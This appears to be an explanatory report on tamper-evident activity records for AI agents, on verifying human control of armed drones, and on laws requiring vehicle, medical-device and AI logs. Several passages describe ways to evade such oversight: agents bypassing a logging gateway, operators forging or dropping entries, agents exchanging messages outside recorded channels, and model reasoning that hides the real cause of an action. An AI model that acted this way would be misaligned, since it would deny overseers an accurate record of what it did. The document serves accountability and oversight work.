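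In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their computers. Zhang's program, PunkGo, checks each action an agent submits against the agent's permissions, can hold the action until a person approves it, and records it in a Merkle tree. Zhang calls PunkGo a kernel, but it runs as an ordinary program, not as the core of an operating system. When an action involves running other software, the agent runs it and reports the result. PunkGo checks only the report's format, so an agent that paid a fraudster could report that it had paid a supplier. Someone with administrator rights could also stop PunkGo and rebuild the whole log.

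Bindschaedler and colleagues instead intercept each tool call before it reaches the tool. In the payment example, a gateway between the agent and the bank could do this, keeping its log and signing key where the agent can't reach them. But the operator controls the gateway and could forge its entries. A confirmation signed by the bank is better evidence because the operator doesn't have the bank's key.

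### When an entry becomes evidence

An entry held only in a computer's memory is lost in a crash. An entry saved to disk survives the crash, but the operator can rewrite it. Once an outsider has a hash covering the entry, the operator can no longer change it undetected.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much waiting for records to reach the disk slows a program. His program decides whether to allow a request to an AI system and returns a signed receipt, which shows whether the record had reached the disk. With four requests in progress at once, writing and signing a record without waiting for the disk took 0.14 milliseconds, and the program handled 27,193 requests a second. Waiting for the disk raised the time to 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 242 requests a second. Beshane built this version after the released prototype of an earlier version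 failed to reproduce the performance he had published.

The receipt also helps reveal missing records. A customer who keeps it can later ask for the matching entry, and an operator that cannot produce the entry has lost or removed it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor a Merkle root on a blockchain after every 100 events to put the log beyond the operator's control. They measured the computation on a test network and estimated that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, but $2.30 on a cheaper chain built on top of it. An agent that performs one action a second would have up to 100 seconds of unanchored entries. Anchoring every ten events would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the cheaper chain's fee to about $23.

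The same researchers edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone did not reveal when the last entry had been edited or deleted, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding Merkle roots exposed every such change. Only anchoring exposed a second, conflicting version of the log.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports a similar result for a small logging library, which detected all 2,000 random alterations to its logs. Nakrani points out that this follows from how hash chains work, so the test shows only that the code is correct. AuditWeave has no anchoring, so whoever controls the storage could still recompute the whole chain.

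Anchored logs do not have to be public. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so the operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand and keep the rest secret.

### Tracing blame among several agents

A purchasing agent may act on a request from a stock-keeping agent, which relied on a count by a warehouse robot. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, present a system for dividing responsibility in such cases. Every agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages that it is acting on. After an accident, the software proceeds as follows:

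1. It discards commands whose effects never reached the accident.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of remaining messages without which the accident would not have happened.
3. It reruns the events without those messages to confirm this.
4. It checks whether the agents that sent them breached duties registered in advance.

Each message in such a set gets a degree of responsibility

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

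where |X| is the number of messages in the set and |W| is the number of other messages whose actual values the calculation has to hold fixed. Suppose two robots each send a command that would be enough to start a machine. Preventing the start means removing both commands, so |X| is 2, |W| is 0, and each robot's responsibility is ½. Simply removing one command at a time would clear both robots, because the machine would still start.

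Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent contributed to the harm and breached a duty, either through a message it signed or by failing to send a required one. Du and Chen prove that Audita therefore never finds an agent culpable if it kept to its duties, even if others arrange events so that its correct action triggers the harm. In their 600 simulations of such plots, the innocent agent was always a cause of the harm, but Audita never found it culpable. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one. Language models asked to judge the same accidents always named a culprit, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

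The proof assumes that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a key. Commercial AI models rarely allow exact reruns, so the evidence for systems that use them is only statistical. On 184 existing logs from systems that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 41 per cent of the time, and language-model judges did so 41 to 51 per cent of the time.

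The guarantee also depends on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the duties, culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. An operator could protect its own agents by registering weak duties, so a regulator or the other companies involved should have to agree to them. Du and Chen also prove that, even with well-written duties, if honest mistakes are possible, no standard based on the record alone can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm.

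### Code written by agents

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, which engineers then approved. The record of a code change usually names a person but not the model that wrote the code, its tools or its instructions.

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, extend in-toto's signed statements to cover AI agents' coding sessions. While an agent works, a program outside its control logs the session. When someone commits the agent's changes, the program signs a statement containing the commit's hash, the hashes of the session logs and the name of an accountable person. If a tool later proves malicious, the operator can look up the sessions that used it and the code they produced.

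A check before release rejects the change if the statement is missing, its signature is invalid or a log doesn't match its hash. If the statement is missing, the check must report a failure, because the code-hosting site GitHub lets a change through when a required check is reported as skipped.

The table compares the six main designs. Their times come from different computers and cover different work, so they show only rough magnitudes.

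| Design | What it mainly secures | Measured cost | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | A log and permission checks outside the agent | About 1.3 ms per action that changes something; about 400 actions a second | Own prototype only |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The order of actions and a single public history | 0.05 ms per event, against 0.02 ms for plain logging | Own prototype, with simulated events and 38 from a real coding agent |
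| Beshane | A record on disk before the reply | 4–32 ms, depending on the number of simultaneous requests | Own prototype only, on one computer |
| Abak | Separate evidence of decision, delivery, execution and effect | Not measured | Own software, plus a checking program by an outsider |
| Du and Chen | Fair attribution among several agents | Computation doubles with each extra candidate cause; about eight are feasible in a second | Own simulated robots, language models solving maths problems, and an outside set of logs |
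| Kainan and Hershman | The link between code and agent sessions | Not measured | No system in operation reported |

Abak's software has had the most independent checking. The outsider's program agreed with the expected results in 17 of 18 cases and, according to the project's records, the expected result was wrong in the remaining case. Audita's perfect scores on robot accidents are weaker evidence because Du and Chen built the benchmark themselves, although they based it on 42 public accident records. None of the six papers reports a test in a real legal dispute.

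### Actions that leave no entry

These measures protect only existing entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for a complete log, because their recorder cannot log actions that bypass it. If the purchasing agent can run commands on a computer and finds the bank password there, it can pay someone without using the gateway. The operator can also switch the recorder off for an hour, or drop an event before its group of 100 is complete, and the log alone will not show the omission.

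Zhang claims completeness only for actions that an agent submits, that its permissions allow and that fit its resource budget. In his test, 15 permitted actions produced entries and five forbidden ones did not, as he intended. An investigator would want to see the forbidden attempts too. If the purchasing agent had tried to open the payroll account five times before paying the fraudster, those attempts would be an important clue.

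Agents may also communicate outside the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination between their simulated agents out of that channel, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility on its scale, though it never assigned too much to any agent. This can also happen in practice, as in the incident at OpenAI, where about 1,200 agents used an internal software store to exchange messages they were not supposed to share.

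Payments are easier to audit than most actions because the bank keeps its own list. An auditor can compare this list with the agent's log, and any payment missing from the log shows that the log is incomplete. A robot's movements seldom have a second, independent record. In Tallinn, the bus's camera filmed the collision, but perhaps no one outside Starship recorded what the robot did a street earlier.

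### Refusing to act without a record

The main remedy is to require each action to be logged before it happens. Only the gateway would hold the bank password, and it would send a payment only after the log entry was on disk. An agent that tried to bypass the gateway would not have the password.

This stops the agent from making unlogged payments, but the operator could still make one itself. A bank could prevent this by refusing orders that lack a receipt from an independent log, much as browsers reject certificates that lack a public log's promise to record them. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway in protected hardware so that outsiders can check that it is the published program. Even then, somebody has to make sure that the gateway is the only route to the bank.

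Beshane's program took about 4 milliseconds to get a record onto disk when it handled one request at a time and 32 milliseconds when it handled eight at once, which is a small delay for a payment. The rate stayed near 243 records a second because the program writes them one after another to keep their order. A robot that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each, so a 4-millisecond delay would be acceptable if its storage were as fast as the test computer's. But 1,000 such robots sharing one central log would produce 10,000 decisions a second, about 41 times what the program can handle. Each robot would need its own log, or the central log would have to write entries in batches, which would delay each decision further.

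Failures to write a record are a more serious problem. Beshane's program stops when this happens, because continuing could leave a gap. If the purchasing gateway followed this rule, a full disk would block every payment, so an attacker could halt the company's purchasing by filling the disk. A delivery robot that followed it could stop in the middle of a road, which would be dangerous. The robot needs an exception that lets it reach the pavement, stop there and report the gap.

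Bindschaedler and colleagues require agents to make a local record before each action but let them keep working when the blockchain is unavailable. This is a reasonable compromise, although it leaves entries open to alteration for longer.

If the gateway logs a payment before sending it, then crashes before recording the bank's answer, nobody can tell from the log whether the money moved. Abak's software reports the evidence as missing rather than assuming that the payment failed. After a restart, the gateway should not simply try again, because it might pay twice. If every order has a unique number, the bank can recognise a repeat. Beshane's program recognises repeats in its own records and returns the original receipt, but it can't control what happens at the bank.

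### Reasons that an agent gives

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Kainan and Hershman include this text in their session logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it differs between models and versions, it may expose private data or trade secrets, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

A log can preserve an agent's written reasoning exactly even if that reasoning misstates why the agent acted. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases in which a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases,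 and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Those models are now old, but a signature on a newer model's reasoning still shows only that someone recorded the text, not that the text reflects the computation behind the action.

The purchasing agent might write that it used the new account because the supplier had changed banks. An investigator can test this explanation by removing the hidden instruction from the invoice, leaving the new account number in place, and running the agent again, preferably many times. If the agent usually questions the new number instead of paying, the hidden instruction probably caused the payment, whatever reason the agent gave. Audita's reruns work in a similar way. Such a test requires the exact inputs, the prompt and the same version of the model, which a commercial provider may have withdrawn.

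The same test works on the delivery robot's network, even though its output contains no verbal explanations. After a crash like the one in Tallinn, investigators could remove the illuminated advertisement from the stored camera images, run the network on the edited images, and check whether it still misses the red light.

### Draft standards for agent records

If a payment involves agents from three companies, an auditor may have to combine three kinds of log. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to define common records that link a user's intent, the delegation of tasks, the permissions and the resulting actions across companies. The request was declined on 6 July 2026, according to the IETF's page for it.

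Several competing proposals remain, but they are Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless renewed or replaced. Anyone can submit one, and publication does not mean that the IETF endorses it. The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (May 2026) has the same aim as the declined request.

The drafts differ on who should sign. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a hash chain with optional signatures. In another IETF draft, AGTP-LOG, the platform that runs the log signs each statement, so an agent can't forge its own history. That draft leaves the details of witnesses to a later version, although witnesses would protect the log against a dishonest platform.

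Other drafts focus on the format of the records. One IETF draft defines a signed record of agent conversations, and different vendors' logs can be translated into it. Another, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), describes packages of evidence for regulators. Its May version was set to expire on 24 November 2026.

In *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, Kamimura (2026) notes that an intact log may still be incomplete and proposes Merkle proofs and sequence numbers as the solution. However, these cannot reveal an action that was never logged.

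An operator that adopts one of these formats now may have to switch later. If it does, it should keep the original signed entries, because the old signatures will not verify against a converted copy.

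## Proving human control of armed drones after an attack

Activity records could also help enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. After a drone strike, an inspector would want to know whether a person had ordered it. She would have to rely largely on the attacking army's own recordings, and armies are more secretive than delivery companies.

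### Why a ban is hard to verify

About 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, according to the *Lawfare* article *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024). Usually a distant operator watches the drone's video and decides what to attack. With different software, the same aircraft could make that decision itself. Sometimes the difference may be just a setting, as *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), also in *Lawfare*, points out.

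A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts under the wings. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since too many countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

Armies would consider software inspections far too intrusive, and a state could install a different version as soon as the inspectors had left. A signed hardware report could show which version a drone had loaded, but an inspector would still have to study the code to find out what that version can do. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, therefore proposes that the treaty require a responsible person to decide on each use of force, and require each state to be able to prove afterwards that somebody did.

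### What the station and the weapon record

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann worked out how to do this for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts. The plan in Gubrud and Altmann (2013), *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, relies on an international treaty organisation and on sealed recorders called glass boxes. Unlike a black box, a glass box has a published design. The plan works like this:

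1. The state registers all its remotely operated weapons with the treaty organisation. Inspectors check the glass boxes on the weapons and at the operators' stations.
2. During an attack, the station records the video and data shown to the operator, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records codes for the operator and the responsible commander, which could be stored on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
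3. When the operator gives the order to attack, the station's glass box stores the time and a hash of this recording. Gubrud and Altmann call the pair a use-of-force identifier.
4. The weapon's glass box detects the shot and stores its time, with a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Immediately after the attack, the station sends its identifier to the weapon's glass box, which stores that too.
6. Inspectors collect the hashes and times on regular visits. The army keeps the recordings.

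The command must come before the shot, though clock errors in the timestamps can make it unclear which came first. If the weapon holds the station's identifier, the two were in contact during the attack.

A thief who stole the organisation's database could tell from the timestamps how often an army attacks. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore slightly too optimistic when they say that the thief would learn nothing useful because the database contains only hashes.

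Altmann's 2024 account keeps this design and adds practical details. Armies could copy the hashes to a national server, and the organisation would download them from there more often than inspectors can visit. The organisation would ask for recordings only once they no longer matter to the fighting, probably within about a year. It could choose attacks at random or respond to a suspicion. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armies already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks.

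### An inquiry from accusation to finding

Suppose a drone destroys a military lorry as the lorry comes out of a tunnel. The army that owned the lorry accuses the attacker of using an autonomous weapon, because its soldiers saw the drone fire within a second of the lorry emerging.

The treaty organisation searches its database for that minute. It finds that station 12 issued a command at 14:02:07 and that drone 310 fired at 14:02:09. The weapon's glass box also holds the station's identifier. In November the organisation asks the attacker for both recordings and recomputes the hashes, which match.

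An inspector then watches the video. The lorry leaves the tunnel at 14:02:02, the operator marks it three seconds later and gives the command two seconds after that. A traffic camera near the tunnel confirms when the lorry came out, so the soldiers probably noticed it late. The organisation finds that the evidence supports the claim that a human made the decision.

If the identifiers had contained no clue to the place, the attacker could have handed over a recording of a different attack made in the same minute. The inspector can also check for this by comparing the recording with the traffic camera footage. Gubrud suggests that the sealed records might include the location.

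Other results would be harder to interpret:

| What the organisation finds | What it suggests | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A recording does not match its hash | The army edited it | Damaged storage |
| The drone fired but holds no identifier | No operator was in contact with it | The enemy jammed the radio link just after the shot |
| The shot came before the command | The drone fired on its own | A faulty clock |
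| The army cannot produce the recording | The army is hiding it | The enemy bombed the station |
| The database has no entry for the attack | The army used an undeclared weapon | Another army carried out the attack |

A treaty would have to settle who bears the burden of proof when recordings are missing. If every missing recording counted as a violation, an enemy could make an honest army look guilty by bombing its control stations, but excusing every loss would let a dishonest army discard incriminating recordings.

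### How a state could cheat

An army could seal a false recording. For example, a program could select the target, send the command through the station and add old footage of an operator's hands, and the hashes would still match and the times would still be in the right order. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. They claim only that their records would be hard to forge, and suggest that the weapon could prompt the operator to confirm each attack.

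Inspectors would therefore need evidence from outside the recordings. Altmann mentions reactions that seem too fast for a human, and swarms that split into more groups than a plausible number of operators could control. A state that staged its recordings would have to slow its drones down to avoid suspicion, giving up some of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive.

A genuine recording may also show a person who approved whatever the computer proposed. In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, cite an investigation that attributed the strike to a likely cause, outdated data in an American targeting system that still listed the school as a military site. Proof that a human had ordered such a strike would be weak evidence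 that anyone had checked the target. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Their recordings would help because an inspector could see what was on the operator's screen and for how long.

The army could also physically tamper with the glass boxes, since it keeps them between inspections. Frequent downloads would leave less time to alter or destroy the hashes, but they would not help if the army had modified the box before the attack.

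An army could avoid the system by using unregistered weapons. Gubrud and Altmann reply that militarily powerful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing, which is hard to hide. Gubrud would add inspections of factories and bases, and expects states' intelligence services to discover any programme large enough to be a strategic threat.

This reply was stronger in 2013 than it is now. Kallenborn notes that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and that Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million drones. Registering a million cheap drones and fitting each with a glass box would take far more work than doing the same for a few hundred large aircraft. Inspectors could check a random sample of declared drones, but this would miss any undeclared ones.

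Kallenborn proposes examining drones that have crashed or been shot down, which investigators can do without the suspected state's cooperation. They may recover flight logs, images and video, and can trace the parts to their makers. A drone that cannot receive remote commands very probably acted on its own, while one without a chip designed for AI probably did not. Intercepted orders could provide further evidence. Kallenborn acknowledges that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and that investigators have no reference copies of the drones' software for comparison. Even so, examining recovered drones is the best of the proposed checks on undeclared weapons.

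Drones that explode on their target also destroy their glass boxes. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the station just before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. This saves the data but weakens the check, because someone at the station could falsify the drone's half of the record.

Finally, a state may refuse to show its recordings because they contain military secrets. Waiting a year protects the plan of an attack, but the video also reveals the quality of the drone's camera, which the army may use for another decade. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal selected details. With a Merkle tree, instead of a single hash of the entire recording, the state could disclose the command and the video of the operator's hands but withhold the view of the target. The inspector could then confirm the command, but not whether the operator was able to recognise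 the target.

If the state refuses to disclose anything, it still cannot claim that it never made a recording, because the organisation holds the hash. The treaty could define the refusal itself as a violation.

### Would states accept it, and would it deter them?

Sceptics doubt that the problem has a technical solution. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable", although it also recommended looking for ways to verify compliance. The political objection is probably more serious, because an army would have to register its weapons, admit inspectors to its bases and later hand over video of its attacks, possibly while still at war.

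The recent history of arms control supports the sceptics. Wan and colleagues examined 128 treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues add that the major powers that blocked verification for the ban on biological weapons in 2001 are now resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

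Gubrud and Altmann assume that states would accept limited inspections because honest states could then refute false accusations and encourage others to comply. Altmann admits that political will is the main obstacle. He and Gubrud also point out that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But states could gain a much larger military advantage from autonomous weapons than from either of these, so they would be more tempted to cheat.

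Imperfect verification could still discourage cheating. Gubrud argues that the ability to investigate suspicious attacks "should be a sufficient deterrent". Kallenborn more cautiously expects investigations after the fact to deter particularly egregious uses, but not all uses.

A rough calculation supports the more cautious view. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 registered attacks in a year, 50 of them autonomous, and the treaty organisation examines 60 at random. Inspectors who recognised every autonomous attack they examined would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, as in the spot checks of training. If staged recordings led them to miss half of those attacks, the chance would still be 78 per cent. If they missed nine in ten, it would be 26 per cent. Frequent violations would be risky even with mediocre inspectors, but a single violation would probably go unnoticed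 unless somebody complained.

Whether the risk deters a state also depends on the penalty. Sanctions imposed a year after an attack may worry a government in peacetime or in a minor conflict, but a government that expects to lose a war within months has little reason to care about them.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Experts have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014 (Blanchard and Goussac, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). On 21 November 2026 the convention's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. They postponed deciding whether it would be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were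 opposed (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

The mandate does not specifically mention verification, judging by the detailed account of the final document in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The experts are to consider how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, what measures would help states implement it, and whether it needs further development. They will first meet from 1 to 5 March 2027 and report in 2028. A supporter of verification could try to raise it as an implementation measure, but a single opponent could keep it out of the report.

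The experts will build on elements they adopted in September 2026. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents. It also called for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks its targets. States would do both themselves, and the draft contained nothing about outside inspectors or sealed records. A later draft required the weapons' operation to be traceable, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC proposed several additions to that draft, but none concerned verification.

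In September the chair also removed a disputed paragraph on manufacturing, a decision Austria regretted, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Without a rule on manufacturing, inspectors would have less reason to visit factories to look for undeclared weapons.

A more basic problem is that Gubrud and Altmann's plan is designed to prove that a person ordered each attack, which the drafts may not require. The 2025 text asked only for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to control in the experts' final report should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. An army might therefore comply by limiting a drone to certain targets, places and times, and then letting it choose when to fire. To check compliance,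 inspectors would need a copy of the limits sealed before launch and a reliable record of where the drone flew and what it attacked. The glass boxes could be adapted to this, but a video of an operator's hands would no longer help.

No state appears to have announced that it has built or tested glass boxes or sealed attack records of this kind. In 2024 Altmann wrote that they still needed development, simulations and a systematic study of cheating, followed by hardware tests by states. He suggests that states could begin before a treaty exists by giving the hashes of their recordings to a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a recording is genuine. The seven countries that proposed negotiating a binding treaty in Geneva, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, could try this in an exercise with their own remotely operated vehicles, without waiting for Russia or the United States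 to agree.

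## Laws that require change and event records

Carmakers that sell in the European Union must document every software update, and laws on medical devices and AI systems require similar records. These laws mostly guard against outside tampering and rely on the company to keep its own records honestly. No treaty requires an army to seal records of its drone attacks.

### Software updates in vehicles

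A carmaker can't sell a new model in the EU until a national authority has approved it. Software updates weaken this check because an updated car may no longer match the one the authority tested. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, addresses this problem, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

Under the original text, UN (2021), manufacturers can give the software behind each approved function an identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for a regulation's number, so software for automated lane keeping, covered by Regulation 157, has an R157SWIN. Inspectors can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. For each number, the manufacturer keeps an auditable register of the software versions before and after every update, with "integrity validation data" for each version. The manufacturer also records the update's purpose, the systems it may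 affect, the vehicles it is for, and confirmation that it passed its tests.

The Regulation covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles, but not pavement robots. If it did cover the delivery robot, the investigator could compare the file on the damaged machine with the register. The identification number alone might not help her, because it has to change only when an update leads to a new or extended approval. If the fine-tuning didn't lead to one, versions 7 and 8 would share a number. The required records also list the vehicles an update was meant for, not those that installed it, so she would still have to examine the robot to find out whether it had installed the update.

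Integrity validation data may be hashes, but the Regulation also accepts checksums, which a forger can easily match with a different file.

The manufacturer must "reasonably" protect updates against manipulation and the numbers stored in the car against unauthorised changes. These duties are aimed at outsiders. The manufacturer keeps the register itself and shows it to the authorities on request, so it could rewrite an entry before they ask. An authority certifies the manufacturer's update process for up to three years and can check it at any time, but this doesn't give the authority an earlier copy of the register for comparison.

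Regulators are still deciding who should check vehicle updates. According to a list of working documents from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Germany reported a case in which one authority certified a manufacturer's update process and another approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. Germany wants the same authority to do both. A British paper warned of "huge consequences" for manufacturers that work with several authorities. Other proposals would extend software identification to more regulations, including those on brakes and steering.

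### What a car records while driving itself

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that steer and control a car's speed for extended periods without further commands from the driver. The regulation has 57 parties (UN, 2020). It originally allowed such systems only up to 60 km/h, and UNECE's *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h.

Each of these cars must have a data storage system for automated driving, which the British research company TRL compares to an aircraft's black box in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*. It logs when the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a timestamp accurate to within a second. It must also be possible to tell which software was on the car at the time of each event, which is what the investigator most wants to know about the robot.

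These entries can show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not what the system's sensors detected. A separate crash recorder, under Regulation 160, stores measurements such as speed and braking. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex does not cover the vehicle's identification number, its location, or the date and time. Investigators can still match the two records because the driving log notes when the crash recorder is triggered.

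Regulation 157 requires "adequate" protection of the log against manipulation, including deletion, but doesn't prescribe a method. The log must survive a serious crash. When its memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. National law governs who may read it and how long the data are kept. Germany, for example, requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

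A UN forum approved rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to a notice of 30 July (UN, 2026), the draft Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. The draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Regulators will therefore depend more heavily on the manufacturer's records.

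The new rules also call for more detailed recordings. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* includes sensor information and the vehicle's motion around the time of a collision. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal, would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In Tallinn, 14 seconds of images would probably have shown the red light, but not whether the robot then waited beside the road for several minutes, as Starship says.

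In the EU, fully automated vehicles already need approval under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The United States belongs to a different UN agreement with a parallel set of rules. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, each country under that agreement starts its own process and may decide not to adopt the rules.

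### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the maker can sell the changed version. This review is slow for software that its maker retrains every few months. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes described in it without a new application.

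The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and their limits.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.

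Suppose a program looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 92 per cent of cases in a separate test set. Under that plan, the maker couldn't release a version that finds only 91 per cent. If the maker wants the program to find broken ribs as well, the maker must submit a new application.

Like an in-toto layout, the plan fixes the required steps before anyone carries them out. But the FDA doesn't check each new version. The maker runs the tests and files the results in its own records, which inspectors may read later. The maker could retrain the program twenty times, test every version on the same images and report only the best score, which would partly reflect luck. If it had to enter a commitment to each version in a witnessed log before testing it, an inspector could see how many attempts it had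 made.

The FDA's Part 11 regulations, from 1997, require a secure, time-stamped audit trail for electronic records, and corrections must not hide earlier entries. This is close to an append-only log, except that the company runs it and no outsider holds a root hash. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would generally not enforce the audit-trail rule while it reconsidered Part 11, although other record-keeping duties remained.

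### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications. The provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control.

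The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 does not require logs to resist tampering, so an ordinary text file on the provider's server could probably satisfy it. The article on cybersecurity requires protection against unauthorised third parties who try to alter the system, but not against the provider itself.

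A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change triggers a new assessment, and a deployer that makes one to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

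The date of the provider's documentation can therefore matter a great deal. After an accident, the provider could add the disputed change to the plan and claim to have foreseen it from the start. A trusted timestamp on the original documentation, which the Act does not require, would expose this if the provider had to hand over the token with the document.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The EU postponed the main starting date of 2 August 2026 because the technical standards were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most high-risk systems on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to describe their changes as minor.

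The duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, already apply. These providers must keep technical documentation, and those with the most powerful models must also track and report serious incidents. The Act does not require them to log every answer. A company that fine-tunes such a model can become a provider itself. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Outsiders could repeat parts of the fine-tuning to check a company's claim that it stayed below this threshold.

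Cars are exempt from the Act's logging article because the EU regulates them through its vehicle rules. The agent that buys spare parts is probably not high-risk. The delivery robot is likely to come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. This regulation fits this case best because it requires machines to collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to their software, and to keep a log of the safety software versions uploaded to them.

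| Law | Status in December 2026 | Protection of the records | Who may see them | How long they must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | In force | Secure storage, with checksums or hashes of the software | Approval authorities and their testing bodies | Approval documents: 10 years after production ends. No separate period for update records |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | "Adequate" protection, by any method | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
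| FDA rules on device records | In force | An audit trail that keeps earlier entries, with limited enforcement | FDA inspectors | The device's expected life, and at least two years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk logs | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Nothing specific | Authorities, on a reasoned request | At least six months |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From January 2027 | Protection of safety software against corruption | Authorities, on a reasoned request | Five years for software versions, one year for data on safety decisions |

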